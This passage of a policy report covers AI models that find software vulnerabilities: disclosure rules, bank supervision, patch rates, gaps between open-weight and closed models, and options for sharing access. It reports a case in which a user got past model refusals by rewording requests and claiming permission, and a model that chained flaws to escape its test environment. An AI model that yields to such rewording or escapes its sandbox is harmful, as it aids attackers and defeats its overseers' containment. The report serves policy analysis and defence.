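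Since 2021, China has required makers of network products to report newly found flaws to the industry ministry within two days. The state therefore learns of flaws that nobody has exploited yet, which could help it attack as well as defend. The European rule mostly avoids this problem because it covers flaws that attackers are already using, but it also does less to prevent the first attack.

### What finance supervisors asked of banks

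Financial authorities first responded to Mythos Preview with warnings and requests. Bessent and Powell met American bank chiefs in April, a similar meeting took place in India, and Japan's regulator issued advice to banks in May. None of these steps gave supervisors new power over banks that took no action.

The binding duties come from older rules:

| Jurisdiction | Standing rule | Does it bind banks? |
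|---|---|---|
| Euro area | Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, banks must scan systems behind critical services at least weekly and set deadlines for installing patches | Yes |
| Australia | Banks must tell the regulator within ten business days about a serious security weakness they cannot fix promptly | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Banks must be able to keep important services running within limits they set for disruption | Yes |
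| India | Organisations must report cyber incidents to CERT-In within six hours | Yes |
| United States | Banks must report serious computer incidents to their regulator within 36 hours | Yes |
| Canada | The regulator expects a report on a serious incident within 24 hours | Through supervisory guidance |

Only the European and Australian rules deal directly with unrepaired flaws. The Australian rule is particularly useful in 2026 because, when several banks report the same unfixed weakness, the regulator can press their common supplier to fix it without waiting for incident reports, which arrive after the damage has begun.

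A bank often depends on that supplier. When Infosys was looking for ways to patch its Finacle banking software in May, the banks that used it could test the patch and prepare to install it, but not write it. Installing a patch quickly is also risky, because a faulty one can stop payments as effectively as an attacker. This is one reason to judge banks both on how fast they patch and on whether they can recover a service.

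American regulators have had to defend their own security too. On December 1, leaders of the Federal Reserve and three other banking regulators told a House committee that they were being "vigilant" after a breach of a Treasury system (Bracken, 2026, *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*). Banks deciding whether to report their software flaws to Gold Eagle, which the Treasury runs, have reason to ask what that breach exposed.

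### Does a 4 percent repair rate mean failure?

In a November review, VulnCheck called Anthropic's results "a staggering failure". Anthropic publishes a ledger of every flaw it has reported or plans to report. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that on November 2 the ledger had 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. About 4% of these 5,083 flaws were therefore marked as fixed.

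Other reasonable calculations give quite different rates:

| Method | Repaired | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger entries marked fixed, November 2 | 217 | 5,083 reported | 4.3% |
| Patches on Anthropic's dashboard, November 2 | 629 | 5,087 reported | 12.4% |
| Patches on Anthropic's dashboard, May 22 | 97 | 1,596 reported | 6.1% |
| Patches as a share of all possible flaws, November 2 | 629 | 37,966 found | 1.7% |

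The dashboard is the better source for repairs because it counts every patch that maintainers have released, whether or not they answered the report. The ledger omits most details until the private repair period ends, which may be why its number is lower. VulnCheck's most damaging figure, 15 additional fixes in two months, comes from the ledger. Over roughly the same period, the dashboard's count rose by 208, from 421 patches to 629.

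In the May figures, which Openwall (2026) copied from the dashboard at the time, the repair rate doubled in just over five months while the number of reports tripled. Repairs sped up, but the number of reported flaws without a patch still rose from about 1,500 to almost 4,500.

More than half of the 4,866 open reports were added to the ledger after early September, so their maintainers could still have been within the usual 90 days. This timing is approximate because Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches. The unreviewed reports also include false alarms and bugs that maintainers have good reason to leave alone. Rejecting a false alarm is the correct response, but it lowers the repair rate.

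The ledger also does not cover flaws that Microsoft and other Glasswing members find and fix in their own products. Those fixes may account for the larger part of the programme's benefit, but outsiders cannot measure their effect.

But VulnCheck is right about the backlog. Patching the flaws already reported would take more than three years at the autumn pace of about 100 a month, even if Anthropic reported no more. Anthropic found almost 12,000 more possible flaws between September and November. Delay also wastes effort, since 18 of the flaws in the September ledger already had a patch when Anthropic reported them.

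### How many flaws attackers use

More than 100,000 software vulnerabilities were recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) from the French technology site Clubic. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

With a share that low, an organisation can safely leave most flaws for later if it can tell which ones are dangerous. But 1.4% of 100,000 is about 1,400 exploited flaws, and because the share held steady while the total doubled, the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled too. That number will probably rise further, because attackers have had little time to use the flaws published in the autumn.

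Attackers have exploited an even smaller share of the flaws credited to Anthropic, 2 out of 442. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. It could equally mean that the programme worked, since the purpose of finding a flaw first is to get it repaired before anyone exploits it.

### Access or repair?

Most defenders are now limited more by their capacity to repair flaws than by their access to Mythos. Anthropic has better access to the model than anyone else, yet it cannot check or report flaws as fast as its models find them. Giving Mythos to another hundred organisations that scan the same open-source code would mostly produce duplicate findings. Since September, any Fable customer has also been able to search source code for vulnerabilities, so companies can start without access to Mythos.

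Access still matters to an organisation that owns important code and employs people who can fix it. Outsiders cannot search a bank's private software, for example, and a bank with a hundred engineers could put a better model to use at once. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, many times the number of patches that maintainers have released in response to its reports. The issues are not directly comparable, but a company with money, staff and control over its systems can repair many of its own flaws.

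This was less true in April, when few people had such a model and a head start mattered a great deal. It could change again if models can one day test patches well enough for maintainers to accept them with little review. Installing the patches would then be the main delay, especially in hospitals and power plants that cannot easily stop their machines.

Governments have so far focused more on sorting reports and setting deadlines than on paying for repairs. Deadlines help when an agency has been slow to install an available patch, but they don't help a volunteer maintainer with 40 unread reports, who needs another engineer.

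## Restricting access or widening it

Maintainers cannot repair flaws as fast as models find them, and both sides of the argument over access cite this. Those who favour restriction want to keep the best hacking models from attackers until more flaws are repaired, while those who favour wider access want more defenders, in more countries, to find and repair them. Anthropic shared Mythos with about fifty organisations from the start, so the disagreement is mainly about who should get access and how soon.

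### The case for restriction

The argument for keeping the group small has four premises:

1. Developers can keep a model within a limited group.
2. Attackers and rival states have nothing as good.
3. Defenders in the group use the time to repair software.
4. Each added user makes a leak more likely.

If all four are true, even countries without access gain from the delay, because they can install the patches that others write.

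Anthropic has only partly succeeded in limiting access. Outsiders got into Mythos Preview on its first day, and Fable gives customers the same model with only classifiers to restrict its use. But even an imperfect restriction can be useful, because Anthropic still controls access to the model and can cut off an intruder or tighten a filter. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights.

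Simple arithmetic partly supports the premise about added users. Suppose each organisation independently has a probability *p* of leaking access within a year. With *n* organisations, the probability of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were half a percent, that probability would be 22% for the original fifty organisations and 63% for the two hundred that Glasswing had by June. The half percent is invented, and the risk varies between real organisations. For example, a spy agency with targets of its own is a bigger risk than a browser maker. The first-day breach came through Anthropic's own vendor, and limiting the number of members doesn't remove that risk.

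Large software companies have used the time to repair a great deal, but operators of industrial equipment have been slow to install patches. IAPS cites a 2024 survey of 150 such operators by the security firm TXOne Networks, in which only 15% installed patches monthly or more often. Almost half blamed a lack of staff or expertise, and almost half feared downtime. In the spring, IAPS also thought that Glasswing did not include Siemens, Rockwell or Schneider Electric, which make control equipment for power grids and factories. Anthropic let power and water operators join in June, but operators usually cannot write patches for the manufacturers' equipment themselves.

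Some critics think attackers already have all they need. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. His prompts were often vague, and the models filled in the technical steps. In more than 1,000 sessions they flagged ten requests as violations, and he got past each refusal by rewording the request and insisting he had permission. Uren concludes that a freely downloadable model could now do the same work. Uren calls keeping dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle" and argues that governments should concentrate on securing systems.

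He is right about ordinary break-ins, which exploit known weaknesses and careless owners. Restriction was meant to delay the spread of a rarer ability, finding unknown flaws in well-made software and writing exploits for them. How long the delay lasts depends on when open-weight models acquire that ability.

### How far behind open-weight models are

General ability is a poor guide to hacking ability. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark when it launched in July. In the joint British and American hacking tests, it was far behind the best American models, averaging 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, compared with their 28.5. NIST reports that Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target in 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the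 best American models did so in 20 on average.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly found that Kimi K3 was much more reliable over long attacks than earlier open-weight models, but had no verified successes on the hardest set of challenges.

The gap in exploit writing narrowed within weeks. In late August, less than five months after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, so anyone could download a model that was nearly as good at writing exploits. In Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). A difference that small could be chance. In a separate test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution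 in 4% of trials and Mythos Preview in 6%.

Kimi K3.1 Pro extended this to whole networks. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that it completed the attack on Doing Life, a range that simulates a small company, in 3 of 10 attempts, while Mythos 5 did so in 2. On a harder version, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 not at all. Neither network had human defenders. Ten attempts are too few to rank two models with such close results, but enough to show that their abilities are similar. Each success cost about $42, and Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks.

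The size of the gap in months depends on the test. Barry gives the highest recent estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using an index from the research group Epoch AI.

| Open-weight model | Test | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June) | AISI's narrow hacking tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | AISI's simulated networks | Just under 7 |
| GLM-5.3 (August) | CAISI's combined benchmarks | About 4 |
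| GLM-5.3 (August) | Epoch AI's hacking index | 6 to 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights in November) | AISI's new networks, compared with Mythos 5 | About 5 |

AISI concludes that the gap between closed and open models has broadly held since July. In spring, it had seen some of the largest jumps in its records among closed models. Open models might have taken much longer than usual to follow or, as Uren implied, hardly any time. They took about as long as usual, which partly vindicates restriction.

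Closed models have also improved. GPT-6 Astra, which was in use by September, completed AISI's Zero Energy network, which Kimi K3.1 Pro did not. If the gap stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model will match GPT-6 Astra between about January and April 2027. Britain's NCSC likewise expects open-weight models to gain the abilities of today's closed models during 2027.

Stopping Chinese companies from copying American models might leave Chinese models further behind. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's models. If he is right, limiting a model's release slows the copying, as Just Security also argued. But restricting Mythos does less to prevent distillation while Fable is on general sale.

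### The case for wider access

People who want to admit more countries also rely on four premises:

1. Countries run much of the same software.
2. An unrepaired system in one country endangers others.
3. Exclusion weakens alliances.
4. Excluded states turn to other suppliers.

Countries do use much of the same software, but this supports wider access less than it seems to. If a Glasswing member repairs a flaw in Linux, a ministry in Nairobi can install the same patch as one in London. Common software is therefore a reason to share patches and help people install them. Access to a model matters more for code that only one country uses, such as its tax system or national identity register, because no foreign company has reason to search that code for flaws.

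Past attacks support the premise about danger to others. *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, describes the 2017 WannaCry attack, which hit over 200,000 computer systems worldwide and disrupted hospitals across England. A more destructive attack, NotPetya, followed weeks later. It began with an infected update to a Ukrainian tax program that few foreigners had heard of, and spread to multinational companies far outside Ukraine.

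However, a patch that would have stopped WannaCry already existed. The victims needed somebody to install it, which a better model for finding flaws would not have done. The two attacks are a good reason to help poorly defended countries, but less of a reason to give them Mythos.

Exclusion has strained alliances but has not broken them. European politicians protested loudly at the June shutdown, but late that month the European Union and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of minerals and other materials for AI. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* quotes A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, as saying that governments had decided to work with American technology where possible and "build around what we can't". Cohere sells alternatives to American models, so Bhadelia had an interest in saying this, but his description roughly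 matched what European governments were doing.

There is less evidence that excluded states change suppliers. Some companies signed backup contracts after June 12, and Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate its July break-in. But while the EU was waiting for Mythos, it turned to OpenAI, another American company. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, suggests that the United States, which has bet on frontier models, may be losing ground to cheaper open ones. Their lower prices would attract customers even if Washington restricted nothing, so it is hard to know how many switched because they were excluded.

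### How long governments waited

The table shows how many days after the announcement of Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, each body's access became public. The last column shows how much time was then left before Moonshot AI published a model that could match Mythos 5, a rough measure of each body's remaining head start.

| Body | Access confirmed | Days after April 7 | Time before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights |
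|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's AISI | Tested the model before its release | 0 | About 7 months |
| Japan's government | June 2 | 56 | About 5 months |
| South Korea's KISA | June 3 | 57 | About 5 months |
| America's CISA | About June 10 | About 64 | About 5 months |
| The EU's ENISA | September 10 | 156 | About 2 months |
| India's CERT-In | November 3 | 210 | Less than a month |
| Most other governments | No access publicly known | | |

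Access depended on the type of agency as well as its nationality. The NSA had the model in April, but CISA, also a US agency, waited slightly longer for it than Japan's government did, which counts against the view that Washington simply put itself ahead of its allies.

Those who waited for Mythos were at less of a disadvantage than the length of the wait suggests, because other tools became available in the meantime. The European Commission had GPT-5.5-Cyber by July 1, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide that day. Fable 5.1, which lets any user search source code for vulnerabilities, came out nine days before the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. By then, a government without Mythos could do much of the same defensive work, though without writing exploits.

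In other ways, the table makes those at the top look better than they should. Japan and South Korea confirmed access to Mythos Preview before reporting any results from it, while ENISA got the stronger Mythos 5. The date an agency repaired its first flaw would be a better measure than the date it got access, but few agencies have published that date.

The bottom row covers most of the world. In early June, Chatham House described governments and central banks outside a small group as excluded, and at risk of depending on American companies for their security. Access has eased since October, when Anthropic began accepting applications. But a government that wants to test its systems with Mythos needs people who can use it and people who can fix the flaws it finds. Poorer countries are often short of both, so being able to apply helps them less than it helps Canada.

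### What excluded countries can use instead

A country could build its own model, but it would probably be weaker. France's Mistral is an obvious European candidate to build one. But in July AISI selected two open-weight models as likely leaders in hacking, and both were Chinese. The leader on Epoch AI's index is also Chinese. Chatham House doubts that the next jump in hacking ability will come from outside the United States or China.

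South Korean companies are trying something narrower. In April, RaonSecure, a security company, and Upstage, an AI developer, agreed to start developing a Korean security model. They want it to plan and carry out test attacks and to detect attacks on other AI systems in real time, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Security Sovereignty Shaken by 'Mythos Shock'*. This is a sensible way to spend a smaller budget. IAPS notes that less capable models inside a system built for one purpose have sometimes outperformed stronger ones. But the companies agreed only to begin development, so a Korean hospital that needed protection in 2026 could not wait for the model.

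Chinese open-weight models are available now. Unlike with Mythos, a government can run one on its own machines without sending any code to a foreign company, and nobody can withdraw or alter it. India had asked Anthropic to host its models locally for similar reasons. Open models can also be cheaper. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

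Running the largest models is harder than downloading them. Kimi K3 has more than two trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they take up more than a terabyte of memory, far more than an office computer has. A ministry can rent the hardware, but then it has to trust whoever owns the data centre. It must also trust the model's developer to some extent, since a model could miss certain flaws or suggest a bad repair. Running the model on an isolated network and having people check its patches reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

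Many organisations will not run any model themselves. Just Security expects schools, hospitals and utilities to move to cloud services from the few companies with early access to the best models. That may well be safer for a small hospital than defending its own servers. But other governments already complain about depending on American companies, and this move would increase that dependence.

Chatham House proposes that middle powers, countries with some influence but no frontier models of their own, work together. They could exchange warnings, send response teams across borders and bargain jointly with developers, who want these countries' trust as customers and a stable digital economy. Chatham House also considers the alternative of aligning with one superpower, for example by offering an American or Chinese company data or energy in return for access. Alignment may bring benefits, but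 it does not guarantee access to the newest model in a crisis.

Negotiating as a group may not get countries access sooner. The EU negotiated for ENISA as a bloc of 27 countries and got confirmed access 100 days after Japan. An American export order and the EU's own caution caused some of that delay, so the comparison is imperfect. Sharing the work, as ENISA and CERT-EU did in their joint search for flaws, looks more promising. A dozen smaller countries could divide up the software they have in common and search it for flaws with whichever models they can get.

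### China's response

Chinese leaders face the same conflict over access, but their companies' most successful products are models that anyone can download, including people who might use them to attack China.

In July, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must encourage open source. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi also called for "security and controllability" in that speech, and argues that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two. Others took Xi's support for open source as a decision in favour of open-weight releases. Earlier in July, Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, had reported analysts' warnings that tighter rules might be close. Officials had also met Alibaba and ByteDance about limiting access to their best models, according to Zafar (2026), in *China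 Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft*.

By September, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, had publicly named Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability, though he did not accuse anyone of using them against China (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* also reported that the models' hacking ability was changing how Beijing saw AI's dangers. Chinese organisations had no early access to Mythos, so they could not use it to find flaws in their own systems before attackers had something similar.

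On October 16, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The controls would ban exports of AI for generating malicious code and restrict exports of AI that helps find software vulnerabilities. They could also restrict models with two trillion parameters or more, such as Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max (Chan, 2026, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*).

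According to EconoTimes, the commerce ministry said the controls would exempt technology already public through open-source releases. Using a model remotely, through an app or website, would not count as exporting it, but sending it abroad for a customer to run would. The US Commerce Department took the opposite approach to remote use in its June order.

The exemption for open-source releases leaves a large gap. A company that needed permission to sell a powerful model to one foreign customer might avoid the rule by publishing the model openly, unless officials treat the first publication as an export. Public comments were due by November 15. Moonshot AI also published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November.

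Chinese companies have started to hold back some abilities themselves. MiniMax found that its new model, M4, could find unknown flaws in widely used software and combine several to escape a test environment. The company removed some abilities from the public version and offers them only to a limited set of research institutions in China. DeepSeek has announced stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) presents these steps as proof of responsibility. Its praise deserves some scepticism because it appeared in the state-run Global Times, but MiniMax's arrangement closely resembles Glasswing in April.

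If other Chinese developers follow MiniMax, open-weight models will fall further behind the best closed ones, and restricting access will work for longer. Excluded countries would then have fewer alternatives, and a government that had planned its defences around free Chinese models could need permission from Beijing as well as Washington.

### Proposals for sharing

The broadest proposal is to give every national cyber agency access. Ireland's cyber agency came close to this in April when it asked developers to involve national response teams. Some agencies might use the model to attack, or belong to a government that would. Developers can reduce this risk by offering some agencies fewer abilities. Anthropic's lowest tier excludes exploit writing, and the company can examine stored requests and withdraw access from an agency that misuses the model. These safeguards work well for countries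 like Kenya or Chile, but they are unlikely to persuade Anthropic to admit China, whose apparent request it refused. European officials also hesitated because of the monitoring. In practice, access would be limited to agencies that Washington tolerates and that accept an American company's oversight.

Developers could share findings instead of models, as South Korea and Japan wanted American companies to do. A list of unrepaired flaws is useful to attackers, however, and an intruder needs no special model to read it. As with access to the model, the danger grows with each recipient. A more limited warning could say, for example, that an urgent patch for a common firewall is due on Tuesday. This would avoid much of the danger because it does not reveal where the flaw is. Asia Business Daily reports another objection, that recipients would still depend on a foreign company's decision about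 what to share and when, though they already depend on software makers for patches. Warnings would also not cover flaws in a country's own tax system, because no foreign company will search it for them.

Tiered licences would make decisions about allies' access more predictable. Just Security calls for a US international strategy that gives allies meaningful access for defence. The closest allies might receive a new model at the same time as American partners, and other countries might receive it a few months later or with more safeguards. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should help set such controls rather than have them imposed.

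Tiers based on alliances would send help to the wrong places, because the countries with the weakest defences are often not close American allies. Washington could instead rank applicants by how well they protect access and how reliably they repair flaws, and publish the criteria. Poor countries would still start near the bottom, but they would know what to improve. Trust is a harder problem, because an ally that had read the June 12 letter would want a promise of notice before any withdrawal, and the Commerce Department would probably want to remain free to withdraw access overnight.

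International bodies are the slowest option. Negotiating the terms could take longer than the four to seven months for which restriction gives an advantage. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, but American developers are unlikely to give a restricted model to a body that China helped to found. China would have similar doubts about one led by the United States.

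Such bodies can be useful without holding a model or a list of flaws. In mid-May, about two weeks before Japan and South Korea got access, Anthropic reportedly agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from major economies. Chatham House suggests that Switzerland, Singapore or Britain could host private channels for use in a crisis. By October, even the United States and China, which are unlikely to share a hacking model, were making progress on a way to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.
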